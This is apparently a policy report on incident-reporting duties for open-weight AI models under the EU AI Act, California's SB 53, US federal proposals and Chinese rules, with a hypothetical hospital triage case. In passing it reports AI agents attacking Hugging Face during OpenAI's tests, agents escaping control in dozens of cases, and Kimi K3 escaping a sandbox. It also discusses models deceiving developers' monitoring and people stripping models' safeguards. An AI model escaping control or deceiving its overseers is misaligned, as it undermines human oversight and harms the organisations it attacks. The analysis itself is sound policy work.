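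**Unauthorised access** covers few cases once a model's weights are open. If the licence lets anyone download, copy and change the weights, a person who does so is authorised, even if that person goes on to hurt someone. Access could still be unauthorised if a thief took the weights before their release (before 27 July, in K3's case) or an intruder replaced the files on the developer's official page with a sabotaged version. The laws do not define "unauthorised", so the word might also cover someone who modified a model in ways its licence forbids, or who gave a false name to a developer that releases weights only to people who identify themselves. On that reading, though, one of two identical injuries from identical models could be reportable and the other not, because of a clause in a licence.

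Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they secure "unreleased model weights" against theft and tampering. The definition of an incident does not make the same distinction between released and unreleased weights.

**Catastrophic risk** fits open-weight models better, because it covers a developer's deployment of a model, which includes publishing its weights. The harm must come from a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

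This definition leaves out much of the harm people could do with downloaded weights, for two reasons. First, the harm must come from a single incident. If a thousand criminals each used the same model, with its safeguards removed, to do $2 million of damage, the total would be $2 billion, but no incident would come near the threshold. Second, the cyberattack branch applies only when the model acts without human oversight. It would cover a billion-dollar attack on a port by an unsupervised agent, but not the same attack by a model that a gang closely directs. With an open-weight model, an attack directed by people is at least as likely as an unsupervised one, since people who remove the safeguards usually have a purpose in mind.

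The definition also excludes information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. An open-weight developer could not use the availability of its own model, or another lab's, to claim this exclusion. Harm from a model combined with other software, as in an agent, still counts if the model materially contributed to it.

An attack that met these conditions would be major news. Arnold and Llerena object that a law covering only massive harm gives governments little new information. A developer might usefully report that its model was involved, but with open weights it may be the last to find out.

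**Loss of control** is better read as the loss of control by the person running the model. The definition of catastrophic risk supports this reading, since it refers to evading the control of a "developer or user". If the term also covered the control that an open-weight developer deliberately gives up by publishing the weights, every download would count. Under the narrower reading, a model that shut down a ventilator against its operator's instructions and injured a patient would qualify, even if it ran on a machine the developer didn't know about.

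But the deadlines start when the developer discovers an incident or has reason to believe one has occurred. The operator or the hospital would find out first, and neither would have a duty under these laws to tell the developer or the state. Developers of closed models can also be late to recognize an incident. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported that Hugging Face had detected and stopped July's intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing. OpenAI could make that connection because it had run the agents. If a stranger were running a copy of an open-weight model, someone would have to tell the developer about the incident.

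The laws put only mild pressure on developers to look for incidents. A large developer must describe in its framework how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and it can be fined for not following that framework, but it decides what to promise. An open-weight developer could promise only to monitor its own service's logs and read its email, and so comply fully while knowing nothing about the copies that other people run. Signatories to the EU Code at least agree to review media reports and incident databases.

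**Deception** is the only one of the four that does not require harm, so only it could cover a near miss. The deception must be "against the frontier developer" and must undermine that developer's controls or monitoring. When a model runs on somebody else's computer, the developer usually has no monitoring there and is not present to be deceived. A model that gives false information to the hospital running it, or hides its actions from a host's filters, has deceived somebody other than the developer. The drafters wrote "developer or user" when they defined catastrophic risk but only "developer" here, which makes it hard to argue that they meant to include users.

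In practice, the deception category covers an open-weight model while its developer is testing it or running it as a service, and very little after that. The safeguards a developer trains into a model travel with every copy, but it seems strained to count them as the developer's controls, because they are part of the model and the definition is about a model getting around controls its developer has placed over it.

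### California's verdict on the Hugging Face breach

The first serious test of California's SB 53 involved a closed developer, OpenAI, and did not lead to a required report. About 700 of the company's agents had taken part in the attack. At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in California's Office of Emergency Services, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under the law, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

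Arnold and Llerena had reached a similar but more tentative view in July. Three of the four kinds of incident require serious physical harm or damage on a huge scale, and there was none, so only deception remained. It was unclear whether the agents had hidden their actions from OpenAI or simply used every means available. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so the exception for tests arguably did not apply. The hardest requirement to meet was that the deception materially increase catastrophic risk, because the actual harm was so far from mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss. Arnold and Llerena would rather have developers report whatever is most likely to change the authorities' understanding of the risks, including surprising capabilities and security failures, before anyone is hurt.

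Several people involved now want a broader law. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported that OpenAI had asked for changes to SB 53, which it once opposed. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks the governor was wrong to veto his earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. SB 53 also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers, taking account of input from the open-source community among others. That review covers who has to report, but not the four kinds of reportable incident, which excluded the Hugging Face breach.

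In the meantime, California has used older laws. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under public nuisance law and the state's ban on unfair business practices (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that agents had got out of its control during tests in more than 80 cases, but it had made only 27 of them public. OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major lab has found (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). If the complaint's figures are right, an investigation backed by a subpoena revealed dozens of cases the public hadn't heard about. A subpoena would work less well on an open-weight developer, which has no records of other people's copies to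 hand over.

### Kimi K3 under the state laws

No state law required a report of K3's escape. SB 53 was the only one in force, and it is uncertain whether K3 passes its threshold of 10^26 operations. On the same rough estimate as for the EU threshold, K3 would reach that figure after about 6 trillion tokens of training text if it used all its parameters on each token, and after about 60 trillion if it used a tenth of them. Even if K3 does pass, and California's law applies to a company in Beijing, the escape would not have met the law's definition of a reportable incident. Nobody was hurt, no catastrophe followed, Frontier had lawful access to the weights, and any deception would have been aimed at Frontier's sandbox rather than Moonshot's controls. Frontier could have sent a report through California's public portal, but the Office of Emergency Services would not have had to review it. If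 K3 had broken into another company and caused $10 million of damage, SB 53 would very probably still not have required a report, although the EU Code would have required one from a signatory.

### Federal steps

In *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) found in mid-September that no single US federal law targeted developers of highly capable AI, and that no incident-reporting system generally required them to disclose dangerous behaviour when they discovered it.

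Some general laws do apply. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Every state requires companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information, and some federal laws add duties in industries such as health care and finance. If someone used a downloaded model to steal a hospital's patient records, the hospital would have to report the theft under these rules. The model's developer would not, unless the incident somehow became material to its own investors. The hospital's notice would cover the stolen data and would not have to say whether the attacker had used AI.

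A White House task force has since demanded disclosures from AI companies and taken up a federal reporting process, and in October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published security practices for AI. Congress has not enacted any of this, but it could still change what developers owe the states, because all three state laws let a developer comply with their incident rules by following a federal standard that the state has designated as at least roughly equivalent. The standard may be a guidance document and need not involve a report to the state, although New York would still want a copy. Illinois also requires the standard to include independent audits. An open-weight developer might prefer reporting to one recipient instead of three.

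Congress is considering several bills. Merken and Scarcella describe one that would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, even if no harm has occurred. Its effect on open-weight models would depend on whether it covered behaviour that outsiders observe, since the developer would not see most evasion by downloaded copies.

In *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the AI policy publication Transformer compared three larger proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. None had passed by 4 December. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. For open-weight models, this could matter more than any reporting duty, because the regulator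 would decide while the developer still had the only copy. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This would give developers a reason to find out what their models do, but possibly also a reason to avoid reporting it. If someone else had retrained an open-weight model before it caused harm, there would also be a dispute over whether they or the original developer were responsible for its actions.

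### Chinese rules

The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so Chinese law could in principle require their developers to file reports that American law does not require. China's main rules on incident reporting are the National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures, which the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, brought into force on 1 November 2025. They apply to network operators, meaning organisations that build or run networks in China or provide services through them. Under the Measures, an incident is an event that harms networks, information systems or the data in them, whether the cause is an attack, a flaw, a fault or human error.

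China's deadlines are much shorter than the American ones. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report an incident that the rules class as "relatively major" or worse, and most other operators have four. A leak of more than a million people's personal information qualifies, as does a direct loss of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000). The operator first reports what it knows about the cause and any clues for tracing the attacker, then sends a fuller account within 30 days of dealing with the incident. The regulator also takes reports from the public, including through a hotline.

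These rules require whoever runs the affected network to report an attack. If an attacker used K3 against a bank in Shanghai, the bank would have to report it, and Moonshot would not unless its own systems were involved. The bank can probably detect an intrusion quickly, but it may not be able to tell which model the attacker used. Moonshot would have to report a serious breach of its own servers, probably including the theft of unreleased weights, but not downloads of public weights, since these don't breach anyone's network.

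The measures do not apply to someone in Ohio who runs K3 on a rented server, or to a hospital in Germany that this person attacks, because neither operates a network in China. Moonshot does, but an attack abroad with a downloaded copy does not harm its network, so Moonshot would not have to report it to Chinese regulators either.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework deals with models more directly. It began in 2024 as guidance from the country's cybersecurity standards committee, and the first version already warned that a security flaw in a foundation model can pass to the models that others build on it. This is the central problem with open-weight models, whether they are modified in Shenzhen or in Europe. Version 3.0 followed in September 2026. But the framework gives developers recommendations rather than legal deadlines and fines, and it cannot bind a foreign user who has downloaded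 the weights. If K3's escape from an American firm's sandbox had led to a real attack on an American company, Moonshot might have chosen to tell the Cyberspace Administration, but the incident reporting measures would not have required it to.

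## The view that the original developer should report

The EU and the three American states with frontier AI laws all require the company that trained the model to report, and publishing the weights does not remove that duty in any of them. Few people argue that only the developer should report, and the usual position is that the developer's duty comes first and other duties build on it. Tse and colleagues write that a developer's own "internal governance remains the foundation" for open-weight models, and they count tracking and reporting serious incidents as part of that governance. They add that internal governance is no longer sufficient, because a developer's controls do not reach the people who retrain or host the model. Z.ai, which co-wrote their framework, would have to file such reports itself.

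### The case for the developer

Suppose a hospital runs a downloaded model that recommends a dangerous dose of one drug. The hospital can describe the error, but only the developer can check whether the training data contained the wrong dose, whether its own tests had shown the same fault, and which other versions share it. The last check matters because many products may be built on one base model, and a flaw in it can cause related failures in all of them. The EU AI Office expects signatories to the EU's Code of Practice to keep detailed records of a model's architecture, tests and safeguards for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, so this information should still exist when an old copy fails.

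The developer is also easy to find. An open-weight model has one original developer, which usually puts its name on the release. Thousands of people may then modify the model, many of them under pseudonyms.

The developer's decision to publish is another reason it should report. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, from the American lab Thinking Machines, acknowledges that release is irreversible and that people can remove a model's trained refusals. A company that understands this and publishes anyway has accepted a risk on behalf of people who had no say in it. Asking it to report the consequences seems a modest condition.

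This view is modest because a duty to report is much lighter than a duty to control. In *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, De Gregorio (2025) objects to laws that make developers monitor or control what others do with their models. He argues that such laws disproportionately burden open-weight developers, who can't see enough of how their models are used, and implicitly favour closed models. This is a good argument against requiring developers to prevent modification, which he calls technically infeasible, but a weak one against requiring them to report what they already know.

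### What a developer can still monitor

How much a developer will know is a harder question. De Gregorio thought the monitoring provisions in the third draft of the EU Code did not address the risks of released weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, read the final version as steering open-weight developers towards safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users, because monitoring after release is so difficult. But the monitoring provision, Measure 3.5, does not exempt open-weight models, and most of its eleven example methods do not require the developer to run the model.

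| Example method in Measure 3.5 | After open release |
|---|---|
| Collecting feedback from users | Works, if users know whom to contact |
| Reporting channels, possibly anonymous | Works |
| Incident reporting forms | Works |
| Bug bounties (payments for finding faults) | Works, and testers need no account with the developer |
| Community evaluations and public leaderboards | Works, and anyone can run the tests |
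| Frequent talks with affected groups | Works |
| Watching software repositories, known malware, forums and social media | Works for whatever people leave in public |
| Supporting outside research | Works, and researchers can examine the weights themselves |
| Logging and analysing inputs and outputs, for instance with watermarks | Logging works only on the developer's own service; users can often remove watermarks |
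| Collecting information on breaches of use restrictions | Works on the developer's own service; elsewhere it depends on public traces or on somebody reporting the breach |
| Monitoring what outsiders cannot see, such as hidden reasoning | Largely stops applying |

Eight of the eleven survive, more than De Gregorio's verdict suggests. But most of the eight rely on somebody choosing to tell the developer, which a hospital might do if it finds a fault but a fraudster won't.

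Watching public sources is the main exception. A developer can search Hugging Face for versions of its model whose uploaders advertise that they have removed the safeguards. It can also check whether malware that security firms have analysed uses its model. Neither needs the modifier's help, though both would miss a copy that someone keeps and uses in private.

Use restrictions are less helpful to a developer than they seem. Özcan and colleagues note that their enforceability is often limited, and cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it. Even an unenforceable restriction defines a type of event that the developer can record. A permissive licence such as Apache 2.0, which Microsoft used for WizardLM-2, has no list of forbidden uses, so the developer has no licence-defined misuse to record.

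The EU AI Office limits the hidden-reasoning example to models without public weights, because anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its reasoning. But an open-weight developer usually has training data that outsiders cannot see, and it could search that data when someone reports a fault.

Signatories that sell products built on their own model must monitor the model in those products. Tse and colleagues suggest using abuse on a developer's hosted service as a proxy for what people do with downloaded copies. If scammers on the hosted service start asking for fake invoices, others are probably making the same requests to downloaded copies. Users of the hosted service are a skewed sample, because people with the most to hide have the most reason to download the weights, but their requests may reveal a kind of misuse that the developer had not thought of.

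Under Measure 9.1 of the Code, signatories must also make it easy for others to report. A button in the app might be enough for a closed model, but an open-weight developer needs something distributed with the files, such as an address in the model card and a form for recording which version was involved, who was hosting it and whether anyone had retrained it. Volunteers who upload a copy may leave the address out. Tse and colleagues observe that people who upload derivatives do not reliably carry over use restrictions, and there is little reason to expect them to carry over contact details more reliably. A signatory may also comply by helping people report to the authorities instead, which would leave the developer no better informed.

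The Code sets no incident-reporting deadline for near misses, but the AI Office can still learn of them through the developer. Before release, a signatory gives the office a Model Report that explains why it considers the model's risks acceptable. If a near miss with that model or a similar one materially undermines the explanation, the signatory must update the report and share the update within five business days of approving it. A signatory in Moonshot's position would have had to consider whether Frontier's account of K3's escape materially undermined its explanation. A host or a victim could supply the facts, but neither could revise the developer's risk assessment.

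### What open-weight developers do after release

Z.ai has taken more precautions than most developers before publishing a model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August 2026 Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks of tests and stronger controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Selected security partners had access first. Tse and colleagues report that Z.ai then widened access, and published the full weights after finishing its safety evaluations. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which works with Z.ai, told Reuters that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* relays his comment and describes a public ledger that Z.ai opened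 at the same time, listing 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. The ledger covers flaws in other people's software, but a company that can maintain it could presumably also maintain a list of incidents involving GLM-5.3.

Z.ai also has some of what it would need to report incidents. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, it claimed to have a tested emergency plan, round-the-clock contacts at government agencies, and the ability to roll back a deployed model worldwide within 12 hours. The rollback cannot affect downloaded copies, but the government contacts would be just as useful for an incident involving one as for an incident on Z.ai's own service. The institute adds that Chinese rules on generative AI services already require Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba to report unlawful content and users' misuse to the authorities.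 These rules mainly address content, not catastrophic harm, and apply to services, so they probably do not cover what a stranger does with the weights.

Thinking Machines released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, after testing versions it had trained to comply with harmful requests. It found those versions no more dangerous than existing open models. For stronger models, it proposes widening access in stages, including a period of monitored public use to learn what misuse to expect "once controls come off". The company promises a fuller framework with criteria for stopping, but it does not commit to monitoring or reporting incidents after the weights are public.

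Thinking Machines also has limited arrangements for hearing from outsiders. Its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives security researchers a reporting procedure and a promise not to sue those who act in good faith, but it offers no bounty. The policy excludes model safety issues, which have a separate email address, and generally excludes services that the company does not control. Someone who found a dangerous fault in a copy of Inkling on another firm's servers could email the company but would not have the policy's legal protection.

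Meta's practice matters more since it returned to publishing the weights of a leading model. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the release of a model that people can run on Apple's desktop computers, where neither Meta nor a host would see how they use it. Meta applies the same safety standards, set out in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (version 2, April 2026), to open and closed releases. It commits to identifying incidents from internal and external sources and to reporting critical ones "as appropriate", which lets it decide who receives a report and when. It also commits to updating its published risk report promptly if a model is involved in a major incident.

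The framework has less detail on how Meta would find out. The company plans to watch for malicious cyber use "across our products", but a copy running on someone else's computer is not really one of its products. Meta lists better methods of monitoring released models as a topic for future research.

Even so, the April framework is an advance. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no serious-incident reporting framework at Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI, so open weights do not explain Meta's lack of one. Anthropic and OpenAI did regularly publish accounts of misuse they had detected, which is much easier for a company that can search its own logs. Z.ai, Thinking Machines and Meta put most of their effort into the period before release, which is sensible because they have the most control then. A legal duty to report after release would therefore require something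 they do not already do in any detail.

### The incentive not to look

If a developer's duty to report begins when it becomes aware of an incident, the developer has an incentive to avoid becoming aware. Suppose two companies release open-weight models that each contribute to ten serious incidents. The first pays bounties, answers its mail and searches the forums. It learns of six incidents and reports them all, but the regulator fines it because one report is late. The second publishes no contact address and learns of none, so it misses no deadline and its model looks safer in the official figures.

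Closed developers face the same temptation, but they accumulate records by running a service, while an open-weight developer can largely choose whether to have any. An open-weight developer may also have noticed that California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on the company's admissions to investigators.

One remedy is to require developers to search for incidents, which the EU Code already does in part. Signatories only have to take the eleven methods in Measure 3.5 into account, so a company could consider a bug bounty and decide against it. Measure 9.1 is firmer because signatories must review outside sources such as the press. A regulator can check this without access to the developer's files. If a newspaper names a model in connection with a death and the developer files nothing, the AI Office can ask why. But such a search mostly finds what is already public, so the report's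 value lies in the developer's analysis. The Act does not specify how hard companies outside the Code must look.

Protecting developers that report early would encourage them to disclose what they learn in private. De Gregorio proposes shielding developers from liability, or giving them grants or tax credits, if they follow good practice in testing, transparency and release. He does not mention incident reports, but a law could extend the idea to them by stopping regulators and claimants from using a prompt report as an admission of fault. The protection should probably go no further, because if it also covered liability for the harm itself, victims would bear the losses.

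Developers also learn more about their models when testers do not fear retaliation. Under the Code, signatories must not retaliate against independent evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days.

A duty to search seems the more important of the two remedies, because a developer that never searches has nothing to report early. But that duty alone would still leave the first of the two imaginary companies worse off than a rival that searched as little as the law allowed.

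### Small teams

Reading incoming complaints takes much more work than filling in a report, because a popular model could bring a small team hundreds of them, many about versions that somebody else has retrained. Under the EU Code, smaller companies can ask the AI Office for help with monitoring and can give less detail in their Model Reports, but the incident deadlines are the same for everyone.

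The usual answer is a size threshold. The EU's threshold of 10^25 training operations already spares most teams that would struggle, since few of them could afford so much computing power. But a compute threshold can also spare companies that need no help. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them on each token. On the same rough estimate as for K3, the training text needed to reach the EU threshold is

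10^25 / (6 × 42 × 10^9) ≈ 4 × 10^13 tokens,

or about 40 trillion. Reaching California's threshold of 10^26 would take about 400 trillion. The model could well pass the first and fall short of the second, in which case one of the world's richest companies would owe California no report about it.

A revenue threshold would include Meta but could exempt a start-up with a more dangerous model. Applying the duty when either the model is capable enough or the developer is rich enough would close the gaps that each threshold leaves on its own. This would also cover many harmless models from large companies, but a model that causes no serious incidents generates few reports.

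### Developers abroad

The EU AI Act also binds developers abroad, but it is hard to get answers from an uncooperative company in Beijing. A foreign provider of a systemic-risk model must appoint an authorised representative, which is meant to help by dealing with the AI Office on the developer's behalf. If the representative resigns because it believes the developer is breaking the rules, it must tell the office why, which would give the office a useful warning.

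However, a representative can pass on only what the developer shares, and a developer that ignores the Act may never appoint one. The Commission's last resort is to restrict a model's access to the EU market. A company that sells access to its model would then lose European customers, but one that only offers free downloads has no sales to lose, and the copies already in Europe would keep working.

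Moonshot and Z.ai sell access to their models as well as publishing the weights, so they have some reason to stay on good terms with European regulators, if only for the sake of their next model. A research group that gives its weights away and sells nothing in Europe could ignore the AI Office with few consequences.

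## The view that whoever runs or modifies the model should report

Under this view, the duty to report falls on deployers, meaning organisations that use an AI system in their own work, and on the companies that adapt models for them. One attraction is that a European regulator can enforce the duty against a hospital in Lyon that runs a model, even if the research group that gave the weights away is abroad and can ignore the regulator. The other is that deployers and the companies that adapt models for them hold most of the evidence.

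### Control and evidence

Buytaert (2026) sets out the principle behind this view in *Responsibility follows control*. He founded Drupal, open-source software for building websites, and supports open weights. In his account, the original developer of an open-weight model controls its training, testing and the decision to release it. Whoever builds a product on the model controls which data and tools the product can reach, which actions need a person's approval, and what it logs. For example, a model used in a coding agent can write a database command, but whether the command runs depends on the permissions people have given the agent.

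Buytaert writes about responsibility in general, not incident reports, but his argument extends to them. If an agent deletes the wrong records, the company running it can look up the command, find out who approved it and quickly withdraw the agent's permissions. The original developer can do none of this and probably won't hear about the deletion. The company can also switch off its own copy of the model, which is the closest thing to a recall that an open-weight model allows.

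European lawmakers have already used a similar idea. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act to ban, among other things, certain systems that generate sexual images of children or intimate images of people without their consent. Its recitals suggest that providers who retain "effective control" over a system, for instance through a web interface, could track and report misuse. They also accept that what counts as a reasonable fix depends on how the provider released the system, for example as open source.

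Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that incident reporting should "span the deployment supply chain" because open weights make it harder for developers to observe incidents. Their memo responds to New York's RAISE Act. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that this act and California's SB 53 place obligations only on model developers. Matias and Zhang cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. They add that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools by early 2026. Someone can build such an agent without training a model, so a law that applies based on the number of training operations does not cover the builder.

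None of these writers wants to excuse the original developer. Buytaert compares AI with cars, where manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet safety standards, drivers have to pass a test, and a bar can lose its licence. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* starts from a different principle, that developers should reduce a model's risks to acceptable levels whether or not they publish the weights. The two principles are compatible, since a developer could have to test a model before release and a hospital that runs it could have to report incidents afterwards. But if several parties share responsibility for an incident, each may assume that another has reported it, so a workable law has to specify who reports first.

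### The EU's chain for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act specifies who must report incidents involving "high-risk" systems, which are products for sensitive uses such as recruitment or credit scoring, or safety components of regulated products. Under Article 73, the provider must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products, in the country where the incident occurred. The provider is the company that puts the finished system on the market under its own name, even if it did not train the underlying model.

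This solves a problem with the EU's rules for models. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model will almost never meet the one-third compute test for becoming the provider of a new model. But if it sells the result as a recruitment tool, it is the provider of a high-risk system, however little compute it used.

The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system probably caused the harm, and no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure. These limits match those in the Code of Practice. The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, and until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could spoil later analysis. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the report, and national authorities must notify the European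 Commission immediately.

Article 26(5) requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's obligations, adapted to the deployer's own position.

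This fallback suits open-source products, whose provider may be a very small firm that doesn't respond at weekends. It is also demanding for the deployer, since a clinic might have to investigate software that somebody else wrote. In some cases there is no separate provider to contact. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, notes that a deployer takes on the provider's obligations if it rebrands a system, substantially modifies it or repurposes it for a high-risk use. A hospital that downloads a general-purpose model and uses it to rank patients would probably be both provider and deployer.

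### When the duties start

These duties do not yet apply. Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the amended start dates, which postpone the Act's main rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment and emergency patient triage. For products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, the rules start on 2 August 2028.

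The delay covers the deployer's duty in Article 26(5) but not Article 73, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the delay also covers the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Until those rules apply, Article 73 covers few or no systems.

Many products will remain outside the high-risk rules even after these dates. If a supplier lawfully put the first unit of a system on the market before the relevant date, the rules apply to that system only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. For other systems, replacing the model inside a product could well count as a significant change, so suppliers have a small incentive to keep using an old open-weight model, which its developer cannot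 withdraw.

The guidance is not final either. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) records that the Commission instead consulted on a draft from 26 September to 7 November 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum found in July 2026 that the final version had not appeared, and it seems not to have appeared since. The draft is also incomplete. In its list of situations in which a deployer may treat the provider as unreachable, only a placeholder follows the entry for 24 hours without a reply. Both 24-hour limits come from this draft, so they could still change.

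### A triage tool in a hospital

Suppose a supplier fine-tunes an open-weight model into a tool that ranks emergency patients by urgency. The supplier first puts the tool on the EU market in January 2028, and the hospital in Lyon buys it. Assume for now that the tool is not legally a medical device. On 6 March the tool rates a patient with sepsis as low risk, the doctor relies on the rating, and the patient suffers lasting organ damage. The Commission's draft guidance gives a very similar case as an example of harm a system causes indirectly.

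On 10 March the hospital reviews the case, identifies the tool's part in it and informs the supplier. The following dates are the latest the rules allow.

| Date in 2028 | Who has to act |
|---|---|
| 11 March | The hospital must have informed the authority. If the supplier has not answered, the hospital takes over its duties. |
| 20 March | The supplier's report is due if the patient has died. |
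| 25 March | The supplier's report is due if the patient has survived with serious harm. |
| 1 April | The authority must have taken appropriate measures, if it received the report on 25 March. |

Open weights make the supplier's investigation easier because the supplier has the exact version of the model that failed. It can preserve a copy, run the patient's data through it again, and test the same data on the original weights to see whether its own fine-tuning introduced the fault. A supplier that used a closed model through an API might find that the developer had since updated or withdrawn it. But neither supplier could inspect the original training data.

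The original developer may never hear of the incident. The hospital informs the supplier and the authority, the supplier reports to the authority, and the authority notifies the Commission, but Article 73 does not require any of them to tell the developer. The AI Office receives reports on high-risk systems directly only in certain cases, mainly when the same company or group made both the model and the system. That condition is not met when an unrelated company builds a product on an open-weight model. If the original model is generally weak at recognising sepsis, tools that other suppliers build on it will have the same weakness. The Commission could spot the pattern if suppliers name the underlying model in their reports and somebody compares them.

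Buytaert's account of Drupal includes a step that the EU's chain lacks. When someone privately reports a flaw in the code, Drupal's security team keeps it quiet while preparing a fix, then publishes an advisory and tells site owners to upgrade. An open-weight developer could help the hospitals and suppliers that want to be safe by sending a similar warning.

Lawmakers could add this step by requiring system providers to send the original developer the technical part of each report, without patient data. If the developer must report to the AI Office about a systemic-risk model, receiving this notice would also start its reporting period, so the developer could no longer avoid the duty by not looking for incidents. The extra work would be modest, although providers may dislike sending details of their failures to a potential competitor.

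If the tool is a medical device, as software that guides treatment often is, Article 73 covers only breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and the draft guidance limits these to significant interference on a large scale. One missed case of sepsis would not qualify. Freshfields explains that the supplier would report the injury under the medical-device rules and use the AI Act only for the fundamental-rights aspect, for instance if the tool consistently underrated patients from one ethnic group. Similar limits apply in finance and critical infrastructure, where companies already report incidents under other laws. This avoids duplicate paperwork, and a medical-device authority is probably a better judge of a clinical injury. But the report may never enter the AI Act's reporting chain, which makes it less likely that anyone connects the failure with the underlying model.

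### The people this leaves out

The main weakness of this view is that criminals do not report themselves. The draft guidance on the Act leaves a second gap by excluding incidents that result from wrong or unexpected use. A supplier would not have to report an incident if a fraudster used its product in a way the supplier could not reasonably have foreseen. The exclusion also gives suppliers a reason to blame incidents on users, such as a doctor.

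Buytaert assigns responsibility for deliberate misuse to the user. That may help a court decide whom to punish, but someone who deliberately misuses a model is unlikely to report it to a regulator. Supporters can reply that no reporting duty makes criminals confess, and that victims or the companies hosting a model may notice an attack. This is true, but the report would then have to come from someone other than the party running the model.

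Buytaert also accepts that if a model made mass-casualty harm much easier, its release could be the last moment when anyone had meaningful control. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model was that dangerous, but he expected that one would be. For such models, his principle puts the main responsibility back on the original developer, before it publishes the weights.

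Private users have no duty to report, because the Act's definition of a deployer leaves out personal, non-professional activity. Someone who runs a model at home for medical advice and is harmed does not have to report it. This seems right, because a law that made households file incident reports would be intrusive and nearly impossible to enforce, and a voluntary channel would probably collect more reports.

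Businesses also have no duty to report when their use is not on the high-risk list. A coding agent that wipes a company's customer records would usually not trigger the duty, even though the company running the agent has the best evidence of such an incident. Herbosch observes that, for AI systems, "property" in the definition of a serious incident appears to mean physical objects, so purely digital damage may not count as harm to property. The draft guidance supports his reading, since it measures harm to property against the cost of repair and the purchase price.

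People who modify a model are a harder case. Someone might remove a model's safeguards, upload the result and never use it. That person controlled a decisive step, but used too little compute to become the model's provider under the usual test, sells no high-risk system and is not a deployer. The control principle implies that they should have some duty, but the reporting rules give them none.

In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) consider making modifiers report the risks and incidents that result from their changes. They object that modifiers range from individuals to large corporations all over the world, that regulation may burden the smallest most, and that a modifier may know too little about the original model to identify the risks. Williams et al. recommend voluntary guidance, along with rules that make original developers reduce the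 risks of later modification. They would add targeted duties for modifiers who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

These objections are stronger against requiring modifiers to test their models than against requiring them to report. A modifier can pass on a hospital's complaint without understanding the original training. A duty to pass on serious complaints would cover companies that publish fine-tuned models under their own names, and some of those models will end up in products like the triage tool. It would do little about a pseudonymous uploader who removed the safeguards on purpose.

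### Compute or use as the trigger

Matias and Zhang would base the rules on what an AI system does. They argue that compute thresholds cannot account for agents, and that autonomy, deployment context and tool use are better measures of risk.

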